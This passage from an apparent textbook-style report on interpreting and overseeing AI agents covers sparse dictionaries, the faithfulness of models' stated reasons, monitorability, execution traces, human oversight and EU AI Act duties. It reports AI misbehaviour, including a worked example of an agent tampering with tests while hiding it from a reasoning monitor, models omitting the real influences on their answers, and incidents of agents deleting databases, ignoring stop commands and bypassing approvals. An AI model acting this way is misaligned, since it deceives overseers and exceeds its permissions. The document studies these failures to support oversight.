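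This design makes retraining fairly easy to follow if the first part stays fixed. The old and new policies then use the same concepts, so the owner can compare their rules line by line. If the first part changes too, "slippery road" may slowly change meaning, and the owner has to recheck it on labelled examples.

### Sparse dictionaries of internal activity

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the concepts in a network without a list from people. It is best known from research on language models, but the method can be applied to any network, including the policy of a robot. Its input is a large record of the activity x in one layer. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and describes each x as

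x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a fixed list of numbers and the f's measure how active each entry of the dictionary is. The f's can't be negative, and training minimises

(squared error of the description) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The second term penalizes activity, so most entries stay at zero in any one situation. The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has numbers, which lets it describe many abstractions that the network stores using the same numbers.

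People interpret an entry by looking at the situations in which it is most active. If one entry in the robot's network is active both on steep streets with a heavy parcel and on gentle wet streets with a weak battery, it could be the robot's risk estimate. If different entries respond to the two kinds of street, the robot may be avoiding them for separate reasons. Either reading is a guess until someone raises or lowers the entries involved and sees how the robot's choice changes, as with the Sokoban agent's plans.

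The number of entries depends partly on the method. A larger dictionary may split one risk estimate into several, such as risk on hills and risk in rain, while a high λ may suppress an entry that is rare but important. An entry's name can also be wrong. An entry that is most active on icy bridges may also be weakly active in places nobody checked, and still affect decisions there.

When two actions have nearly equal values, a small error in the description can reverse the decision, just as a small training update can. Squared error is therefore a poor measure of fidelity for a policy. A more informative test is to replace the network's original activity with the description, then measure how often the policy chooses the same action and how much return it earns.

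A dictionary is fitted to one layer of one network. It may still describe the activity well after a small update, and a growing error is a sign that something has changed. A network trained from a new random start needs a new dictionary. The owner can try to match entries between the old and new dictionaries by running both networks on the same situations and looking for pairs of entries that are active together. An entry without a partner may be a new abstraction, or it may be an accident of fitting, since two dictionaries for the same network can differ. To measure how often such accidents occur, the owner should first fit two dictionaries to the old network and count the entries that fail to match.

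## Whether language-model agents can report what they weighed

Unlike a chess network, which outputs moves and forecasts, an agent built on a language model can write out its reasoning before it acts, and its owner can ask it afterwards how much each factor mattered. If these statements were accurate, the owner would hardly need Shapley values or probes. The agent might even be able to describe an abstraction that combines many features, because the same network computes the abstraction and writes the explanation.

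A language-model agent's explanation of its choice is another output of the same policy that made the choice. A model that has learned from human writing can produce the reasons people usually give for such a choice, whatever led to it. The network may also compute the choice one way and the explanation another. Finding out whether this has happened requires experiments on the agent's behaviour, because it can't be seen from the explanation.

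### Testing a stated reason

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which of two applicants was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was an intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose B 74% of the time. It mentioned traits or skills in 85% of its explanations and age in 62%, but never mentioned gender.

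The researchers then swapped the two genders and changed nothing else. The model now chose B, who had become a man, only 30% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. That is a drop of 44 percentage points. With 100 trials of each version, chance would rarely produce a difference larger than about 14 points.

The same test works on other agents:

1. Choose a factor that the agent can observe, such as an applicant's gender.
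2. Write two versions of the situation that differ only in that factor.
3. Run the agent many times on each version and measure how much its choices differ.
4. Record how important the agent's explanations make the factor, either as a number or by how often they mention it.
5. Repeat this for the other factors, and check whether those with large effects are also those that the explanations present as important.

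The second step is the hardest. Making an applicant older also suggests more experience, so the agent might change its choice because of either the age or the experience. As with any measure of feature importance, the result holds only for situations like those tested.

### Preferences that researchers set in advance

An agent's real preferences are usually unknown, which makes its reports hard to check. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this by giving two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, preferences of the researchers' own making. They invented 100 decision makers, each of whom faced one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between two flats. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew the importance of each attribute at random between −100 and 100. Macbeth then took the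 option with the higher score:

score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ω₅x₅,

where the ω's are the importances and the x's are the option's attributes on a common scale. The models trained on 50 choices by each decision maker, or 5,000 in all, but never saw the importances themselves.

The researchers next had the models make 50 new choices for each decision maker, and used these choices to estimate how much weight the models actually gave each attribute. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model, so the models had largely adopted the intended preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models to state how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models couldn't infer this from their earlier choices, which did not appear in these conversations.

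The stated importances correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the higher figures cannot be explained by guesses based on what people usually like in a flat.

Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models 50 examples of correct reports about half of the decision makers and tested them on the other half. They also tested whether practice of this kind improved reports about new decision makers, for whom the models relied on preferences they already had. The table shows the correlations between stated and estimated importances:

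| Preferences | Practice in reporting | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the researchers | No | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Set by the researchers | Yes | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Already in the model | No | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Already in the model | Yes | 0.71 | 0.70 |

If the importances roughly follow a bell curve, a report with a correlation of 0.54 puts two attributes in the right order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A report with a correlation of 0.74 does so about 77% of the time. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

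The models can therefore report something real about their decisions, but it is less clear how they do it. Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them, without inspecting the calculation behind a choice. Common sense could explain more of the results in the last two rows, because a model's choices for a new character and its reports about them can both follow ordinary assumptions about that character. Practice may also have taught the models how to use the scale, including its negative half.

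### Reasons that matter and reasons that appear

Matton and colleagues used choices that the researchers had not trained the models to make. For each question, GPT-4o listed the separate pieces of information, which they call concepts, and rewrote the question with one of them removed or changed. The effect of a piece of information is the average over the rewritten versions of

Σ P′(y) ln [P′(y) / P(y)],

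where P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, P′(y) is its probability after the change, and the sum runs over the answers. The effect is zero if the answers stay the same and grows as they diverge. Swapping the genders of the two nurses gives 0.3 ln(0.3/0.74) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.26), or about 0.42. The stated importance is the share of explanations that imply the information influenced the answer, which for gender was zero. Faithfulness is then the correlation between effect and stated importance across all the pieces of information in a question.

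Researchers tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 responses to each version of each question.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The 90% intervals for GPT-4o are wide, from 0.24 to 0.86 on social bias and from 0.05 to 0.65 on medicine, so the table doesn't establish that one model is more faithful than another.

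The individual questions are more informative than the averages. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. GPT-4o had to say which of them is generally incompetent, and it nearly always answered that this was impossible to determine. Its explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help.

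Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid judgements when a question mentions social identity. The answer was sensible, but the model attributed it to ambiguous evidence and left out what had triggered it. GPT-3.5 scored much better on this question because what the men were doing did influence its answers. But its explanations also left out wealth, and it was more than twice as likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent when he was the rich one. The explanations of a higher-scoring model can therefore leave out a more harmful influence.

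One medical question concerned a severely underweight young woman who had collapsed and was refusing treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. This result needs some caution because removing one fact from a medical case can change what the others imply. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when facts are correlated, and that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when rewriting the questions.

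### Hints that change the answer

Another way to test written reasoning is to add something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that a hint could change a model's answer without appearing in the reasoning.

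It is hard to calculate how often a model mentions a hint that changed its answer, because some runs would have produced the same answer without the hint. Suppose a model chooses C in 10 of 100 runs without a hint pointing to C, and in 60 of 100 with it. The hint probably accounts for about 50 of those 60 answers, since the model would have chosen C in the other 10 anyway. If 20 of the 60 runs mention the hint, the rate among the 50 it changed could be as high as 40% (20 in 50), or as low as 20% (10 in 50) if the other 10 runs all mentioned it.

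*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, were much more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. That comparison used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. *Lie to Me* also notes that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning, as well as on the model. A result for hints in exams may therefore be weak evidence about the faithfulness of an agent that books flights.

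Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary test questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments must then justify an answer that the model reached in some other way. Reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful.

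Researchers can also edit the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and then let the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same when half of the steps are missing, those steps probably did not determine it. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the text influenced the decision, although something unmentioned may have influenced it too.

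### Why the results differ

Two studies found that language models' reports of what they weighed were better than chance but far from complete. Plunkett and colleagues present their findings as good news about self-report, and Matton and colleagues present theirs as a warning, but the scores are quite similar. GPT-4o, which both groups tested, scored 0.54 and 0.46 in the first study, before it was trained to report, and 0.56 and 0.34 in the second. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Plunkett and colleagues counted whether an attribute raised or lowered an option's appeal, while Matton and colleagues measured only the size of an effect.

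The tasks differ in what they allow a model to leave out. Plunkett and colleagues asked for a number for each of five named attributes, so the model had to give one for ceiling height. In the other tests, the model wrote an explanation and could leave out any factor. GPT-3.5 didn't mention gender, but it might have given gender a high number if asked for one. Asking for a number in the nurse experiment would have tested this.

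The factors also differ in whether training discourages a model from reporting them. Nothing in training discourages it from reporting that high ceilings matter, but developers train models not to base decisions on gender, a man's wealth or a leaked answer, or at least not to write that they do. The reports are therefore likely to be least accurate about the factors an overseer most wants to know about.

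Some influences may also never reach the part of the network that produces reports. A model might be able to describe the information it uses when it deliberately compares five listed attributes, but not a habit that biases its choice. Testing this requires measurements inside the network.

### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for a division in Claude models between processing the models can report and processing they can't. A summary by Anthropic, which makes the models, compares this division to one in the human brain (*A global workspace in language models*, 2026). People can describe a plan to go shopping, but not the brain activity that keeps adjusting their posture.

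To find what a model can put into words, the researchers measured how a small change in the activity h at one layer changes the activity in the final layer, now or later in the text. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers J. Leaving out a rescaling step, each word then gets

score = u · (J h),

where u is the list of numbers that the model's output step uses for that word. A high score means that the current activity tends to make the model say the word at some point, even if it isn't about to. Averaging over many texts matters because it separates a general readiness to say a word from the way one particular text happens to continue.

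The researchers then changed the activity to see what depended on it. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such replacements produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The words therefore described intermediate steps the model used.

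Other behaviour didn't depend on this component. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the network, the model reported that the passage was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages.

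In a second experiment, the model continued text with lines of a certain width and broke its own lines at about the right place. No numbers appeared among the high-scoring words while it did so. When asked how many characters a line contained, it answered correctly, and numbers did appear among those words. Changing those numbers changed its answer but not where it broke lines when continuing the text.

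In these experiments, the model reported the line width accurately, and its report matched how it wrote. But the report came from a copy of the information that the model did not use when writing, which the behavioural test can fail to detect. Further training could therefore change which features matter most to how the model breaks lines without changing the reasons it gives.

Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 words are active at once in the middle layers, and that these account for less than 10% of the variation in the network's activity. Much of the remaining variation concerns grammar and other routine processing, and variation doesn't measure influence on a decision, so the estimate doesn't imply that models can report only a tenth of their reasons. The method also finds only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses in a single unit, usually a short word. An abstraction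 like the delivery robot's combined risk estimate might need a whole phrase or have no name, and a sparse dictionary would then be a better place to look for it.

A model may also fail to report something it could put into words. In another test, the researchers found pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one to the other. They then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the outcome it had ranked lower. Right after this choice, the word "BUT" scored highly inside the network. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for the option it had been given and never returned to its own preference. When the opening instead contained a factual mistake or a choice that plainly contradicted a character's views, the model argued for the wrong option only 3% of the time.

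### How further training changes the link

Training can make written reasoning more or less faithful, depending on what it rewards. If the reward depends only on the final result, the reasoning tends to persist where it helps produce that result, as it often does on hard problems. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the verbalizable part of Claude's network activity, its results on school mathematics problems held up much better if it wrote out the steps than if it answered at once. The text had apparently taken over storing the intermediate results. On easy problems the text may be unnecessary, and training then does little to keep it accurate.

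Basing rewards on the reasoning text itself is riskier. Suppose a coding agent can either try to solve a task properly, which works 40% of the time, or tamper with the test so that it always passes. A pass earns 1 point, and a program that checks the agent's reasoning deducts 0.8 points if the reasoning mentions tampering.

| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the task properly | 0.4 |
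| Tampers and writes about it | 0.2 |
| Tampers and doesn't write about it | 1.0 |

Training pushes the agent towards the last row. A larger deduction doesn't change this, because it applies only to the middle row. The deduction removes the evidence of tampering but not the reason for it. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers therefore consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on their written reasoning. They hope that training models to report accurately could improve the reasoning without the same risk, but they tested this training only on choices between options with listed attributes.

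Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with relevant ethical principles. The training did not reward anything the model did in the tasks, but its behaviour improved on uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "ethical" became active inside the network. Suppressing this activity removed most of the improvement. Training what a model would say about a situation can therefore change how it acts in that situation, which suggests that its reports and decisions share some internal variables.

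Their measurements show that a model's internal signals can change a lot during training while its visible answers look ordinary. They gave 40 ordinary coding requests to four checkpoints of a model that another group had deliberately taught to cheat on programming tasks. At the start of each answer, they counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among those with the highest scores. Such words were almost absent in the normal model, common after training on documents that described cheating, and more common still after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Safety training only partly reduced them. The counts don't measure how faithful the written reasoning was at each checkpoint, and the word list would miss a disposition that nobody had thought to look for.

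A related property, monitorability, is how well someone reading the reasoning can detect what they need to know. *Lie to Me* distinguishes this from faithfulness, because reasoning that looks faithful can still omit a key factor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Training may not be the only reason, because Fortune (2026) reports that Astra also has a new architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. To isolate the effect of training, a developer would have to run the same tests on successive checkpoints of one model.

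### Explaining a whole run

Even a perfect account of one decision may not explain why an agent failed. Suppose a customer asks a travel-booking agent for a flight on 12 May. At its third step the agent notes the date as 21 May, and at its ninth it books a flight for the 21st. An attribution for the booking would correctly show that it depended on the date in the agent's notes. But the booking was reasonable given those notes, and the mistake was writing down the wrong date six steps earlier.

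Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, therefore argue that the thing to explain is the whole sequence

(s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …),

where s is what the agent has on record at each step, a is its action and o is what it observes next. A log of this sequence is called an execution trace. They compared feature attributions with explanations based on traces, using three sets of tasks.

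The first task was to classify job advertisements as IT or non-IT. The researchers changed the texts slightly and checked whether the attributions still ranked the words in a similar order. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple model that counts words and 0.61 for a small neural network. This measures stability, not faithfulness, since a method could give the same wrong ranking every time.

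The other two were agent benchmarks. In one, an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 airline customer-service requests. In the other, an agent based on GPT-4.1 did 33 tasks that required finding information on the web. GPT-5 checked each trace for six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool, departing from the plan, or losing track of the current situation. It was not told whether the agent had succeeded.

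On the airline tasks, losing track was the problem most strongly associated with failure. It occurred in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 38% of runs with this problem and 74% of runs without it. On the web tasks, choosing the wrong tool occurred in 48% of failed runs and no successful ones.

These results are suggestive but rest on few runs. The airline percentages match 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. If the problem were unrelated to failure, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With six kinds of problem, the chance of at least one such gap is closer to 15%, if they are independent. The web result is weaker because only two runs succeeded. Even if tool-choice problems were unrelated to success, both successes would fall among the runs without them about 29%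 of the time.

Chaduvula and colleagues connected the two approaches by reducing each airline run to six yes-or-no answers, one for each kind of problem. They trained a simple model to predict success from these answers and computed SHAP values for it. Departing from the customer's intent had the highest average SHAP value, 0.47, followed by losing track and using a tool incorrectly, both at 0.42. But agents that used a tool incorrectly succeeded more often than those that did not, 70% to 57%. The researchers suggest that such errors are often minor and may occur more in runs where the agent attempts something complicated. A high SHAP value here meant only that the answer helped predict success, so it couldn't show where a particular run had gone wrong.

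Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attributions cannot reliably diagnose agents' failures. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they computed attributions for the model that predicted success, not for the agent's own choices. A stronger argument for their conclusion is that an attribution covers the inputs to one decision, while a failure may depend on how several decisions followed from each other.

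A trace records what the agent wrote, did and observed, but not what happened inside the network between those steps, and what the agent wrote can be as unfaithful as any other explanation. The researchers recommend checking each stated intention against the action that followed, and replaying runs where possible. In the flight example, the developer could restart the agent from its third step with the date in its note corrected to 12 May. If the agent books the right flight with the corrected date but keeps booking the wrong one in reruns where the note still reads 21 May, the misrecorded date caused the failure.

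## What human overseers can and cannot check

Suppose a dispatcher supervises all the delivery robots in a town. She has to predict what a robot will do next to know which deliveries need her attention. She also has to notice when a robot starts basing its decisions on something different, judge whether the new basis is acceptable, and, if it isn't, stop the robot before it does harm. The two kinds of change make different parts of her job harder.

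| Task | A feature becomes more or less important | The agent decides through an unnamed abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Old expectations fail wherever that feature matters | Expectations fail for unfamiliar combinations of features |
| Notice the change | Possible with a comparison on the same situations | Feature importances may barely move |
| Judge the new basis | Fairly easy, because the feature has a name | Hard, because nobody can say what the agent responds to |
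| Intervene in time | Depends mostly on the available controls | Also depends on the controls, but one internal choice may govern many steps |

A feature importance shift mainly makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict. If a robot begins to avoid wet streets, its first detour will surprise the dispatcher, but she can easily decide whether she approves once someone tells her the reason. An unnamed abstraction mainly makes it harder for overseers to judge what the agent is doing. It can also delay intervention. A robot that has internally chosen "go to the bridge" may then make forty ordinary steering moves, and a dispatcher who checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong until the robot is on the bridge.

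### Expectations that an update makes obsolete

People who work with an AI system learn where it goes wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make a system more accurate and still worsen people's results with it, because the new version makes mistakes they haven't learned to expect.

Suppose the dispatcher receives a recommended route for each of 100 parcels. The old version is right for all 80 flat routes and wrong for all 20 hill routes. She has learned this, so she plans the hill routes herself and gets 18 right. The updated version is right for every hill route but wrong for 10 flat routes near the market.

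| | Old version | Updated version, old habits | Updated version, new habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct final choices | 98 | 88 | 99 |

If she keeps her old habits, she accepts the 10 bad market routes and overrules 20 good hill routes. This loss comes entirely from her outdated expectations. The update helps if she learns the new pattern and plans the market routes herself, getting 9 of the 10 right.

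Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits users' earlier experience. One measure is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which is 70 out of 80 here, or 87.5%. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed a penalty for new errors, roughly of the form

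loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right).

A larger penalty weight λ preserves more of the old version's correct answers but may reduce accuracy. Users may also rely on the system for different cases, so *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user. One version of the method improved the trade-off by 60.5% for one user group and 3.9% for another. The groups have labels such as "Wife" and "Own-child", so they seem to be categories of records in a data set rather than people who had worked with the system.

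These results concern classifiers that advise a person, whereas an agent's mistakes may also change the situations it faces later. A compatible update may still change what the decisions are based on. It could preserve every correct answer on the test cases but reach those answers through different features, much as the CoinRun agents could collect coins by running to the end of the level.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

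People can also mispredict a policy that hasn't changed if they have only seen it in situations like those it trained in. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested whether better examples of an agent's behavior would help. The agent moved through four connected rooms in a simple grid world. It had trained starting in the top-left room and usually reached its goal from there, but usually failed when it started in the room used in the first test.

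The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online job platform. Each watched ten videos of the agent and then answered ten questions. One group saw randomly chosen runs from the training room. Another saw runs from the same room that included the moments when the policy was most certain of its action. A third group saw runs in which a separate program first steered the agent to a randomly chosen reachable place, and the agent's own policy then took over. Frost and colleagues call these runs counterfactual because they show what the agent would do if it were somewhere unusual.

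In one task, participants saw the agent in a new room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. In the other, they predicted whether it would reach the goal.

| Videos shown | Chose the right video | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Moments of high certainty | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual runs | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would give 33% on the first task, so the people who saw random runs did far worse than chance. They had probably watched little except success, and one of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded. Frost and colleagues report anecdotally that some participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The random runs seem to have created unjustified trust. The counterfactual videos removed this effect, but the people who watched them still did only about as well as chance.

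On the second task, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Each of the two agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always predicted failure would have scored 75%, which is higher than any group's score.

The study was small, with 10 people per group in the first task and 17 to 21 in the second. A developer with more time and experience might learn more from the same videos. But the rooms were simple, and the researchers could write a program that reached every part of them. Frost and colleagues expect the method to help little when the agent starts somewhere it could not have reached in training, or when its actions have different effects throughout the environment than they did in training. They tested only prediction, not whether participants would notice if the policy were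 replaced.

### Failures that people have documented

Experiments like this last minutes, while an agent in use may change over weeks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for such failures in two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 records against the original news reports and kept the 695 in which a real agent had caused harm through its interaction with people.

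The researchers also screened 280 of the records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the total. All 23 fitted the categories the researchers had already defined.

One incident can belong to several of these 12 categories. Wang and colleagues also rated each agent's autonomy as low if a person was involved each time the agent contributed, and high if the agent took the lead between a person's instructions and checks. Of the 695 incidents, 453 involved low autonomy and 242 high.

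The category closest to a changed basis for decisions is "accumulated behavioral drift", in which an agent moves away from its role or from what its user wants over repeated interactions. Of its 56 cases, 43 have low autonomy and 13 have high. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began to post racist and antisemitic messages within sixteen hours of its release, as hostile users fed it material. ChatGPT addressed people by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even if they had switched off its memory. An agent based on Claude ran a vending business in an office for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to cut prices, and it eventually gave away its stock, bought a live fish and went broke.

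These cases show that agents' behaviour drifts in practice, but not what changed inside the agents. The vending agent may have kept the same policy throughout and responded to a growing record of customers' arguments. Nobody measured whether those arguments had come to influence its decisions more than profit did. The collection also can't show how common hidden shifts are. A journalist has to notice a failure before it reaches a public database, so an agent that changes its basis for decisions without visible harm never appears there. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record, not how often each failure happens.

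In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved highly autonomous agents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another 42 incidents, people tried to regain control and failed. For example, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a researcher's email and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone. Better explanations would have been little help at that point. The agent had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and shut it down.

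Requiring a person's approval can fail too. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug, which let it make a change without the required approval from two people. The change took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. People also supervise less closely after long periods without trouble. Before a fatal Tesla crash, the driver had used the Autopilot system regularly for months. On his last trip, it was engaged for 37 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite repeated warnings.

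### Changes that overseers can see only in part

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that overseers tend to watch the parts of an agent that matter least. The argument divides a language-model agent into five layers: its original training on text, the later training that shapes its behaviour, its written description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its parameters while it is in use. Each layer gets a difficulty score,

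difficulty = rate of change × effect on behaviour × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05),

where every quantity lies between 0 and 1.

| Layer | Rate of change | Effect | Reversibility | Visibility | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
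| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Changes to parameters in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

An overseer can read the agent's self-description and undo any edit to it. Memory is harder to check, because someone who reads a stored note can't tell how strongly it will affect later decisions. Tallam worries about many small changes that each seem reasonable but together produce behaviour that nobody approved. Undoing a visible change may also come too late if it has already influenced the memories the agent stored.

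Tallam chose the numbers in the table to illustrate the argument, so they are not evidence for it. Many agents never change their parameters while in use. For these agents, the score in the table's last row would be zero, and memory would be the hardest layer to oversee.

The evidence comes from two small experiments. In the first, GPT-4.1 mini started with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent collect memories, and then restored the original. Another model rated how decisive the answers were on five tasks, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract. The average was 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 after the edit, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was therefore

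(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

However, the agent's memories came from users who asked for quick answers with few caveats, and one had told it to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent that reads these memories and answers quickly may just be following its users' wishes. To find out whether the edited description had a lasting effect, Tallam would have had to compare this agent with one that had the same users but kept the original description.

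The second experiment used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks and replaced the rating with a numerical distance between answers. After the restoration, on average 78% and 80% of the distance from the original answers remained. But the memory was now a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared in advance, so it couldn't reflect the edit to the self-description. The result may show only that 50 unrelated notes in the prompt change how a model answers, and Tallam acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this from a lasting effect of memory.

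In both experiments, a reviewer could have read the whole memory, so neither tested whether important changes escape inspection. Feng and colleagues provide better evidence of this, because they reworded skill banks in ways that looked harmless to a reader but changed whether the agent succeeded on many tasks.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. Suppose a system that ranks job applicants starts to rely less on their experience and more on their postcode, while its measured accuracy stays the same.

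Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately (Future of Life Institute, *Article 13*). Its instructions must also be complete, correct and clear (RGPD, *Article 13*). If the instructions describe the ranking as depending mainly on experience, the shift has made them incorrect, but every sentence in them may still be true if they never described the basis of the ranking.

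The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override it, and stop the system safely. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". They cover all four of the dispatcher's tasks to some extent, but they don't explicitly require anyone to measure feature importance. If the system shifted from relying on experience to relying on postcode and its accuracy stayed steady, the change might not look like an anomaly.

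The rules on modification are stricter in one respect, because a system may need a new assessment even if its accuracy holds steady. *Article 43* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". *Recital 128* (European Commission) includes in this any change that may affect compliance. If postcode stands in for ethnic origin, an update that relies on postcode may well affect compliance, but someone first has to discover that it does.

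If a system continues to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed, and described them in the technical documentation. If the provider documented only that accuracy would stay between 85% and 90%, this exception does not seem to cover a switch to relying on postcodes, even if accuracy stays within that range. The exception refers to changes in the system as well as in its performance, and nobody assessed this change. The text does not address this case directly, so the provider might argue that any learning within the range is covered.

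A change in the applicants alone does not modify the system, though it may shift the system's feature importances. The oversight duties still apply.

These duties are not yet in force. An amending law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which concerns products that other EU safety laws regulate.

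### Reviewing an updated agent

The owner of an agent can go further than the Act explicitly requires. Suppose the delivery robot's old version avoids the market street when it is crowded, while the update avoids it every afternoon, crowded or not. In the owner's records, the market is crowded every afternoon and empty every morning, so the two versions behave identically under those conditions.

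The owner first saves a fixed set of test situations and runs both versions of the agent on them. Each situation has to include everything the agent uses, including its notes, skill bank and sensor readings. This test finds many ordinary changes, but it can't find the switch from crowds to the clock if every situation comes from the records. It can also miss rare situations. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 decisions, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. Even if the two versions agree on all 1,000, they could still disagree on about 30 in every 10,000 decisions. The owner should therefore add dangerous situations deliberately.

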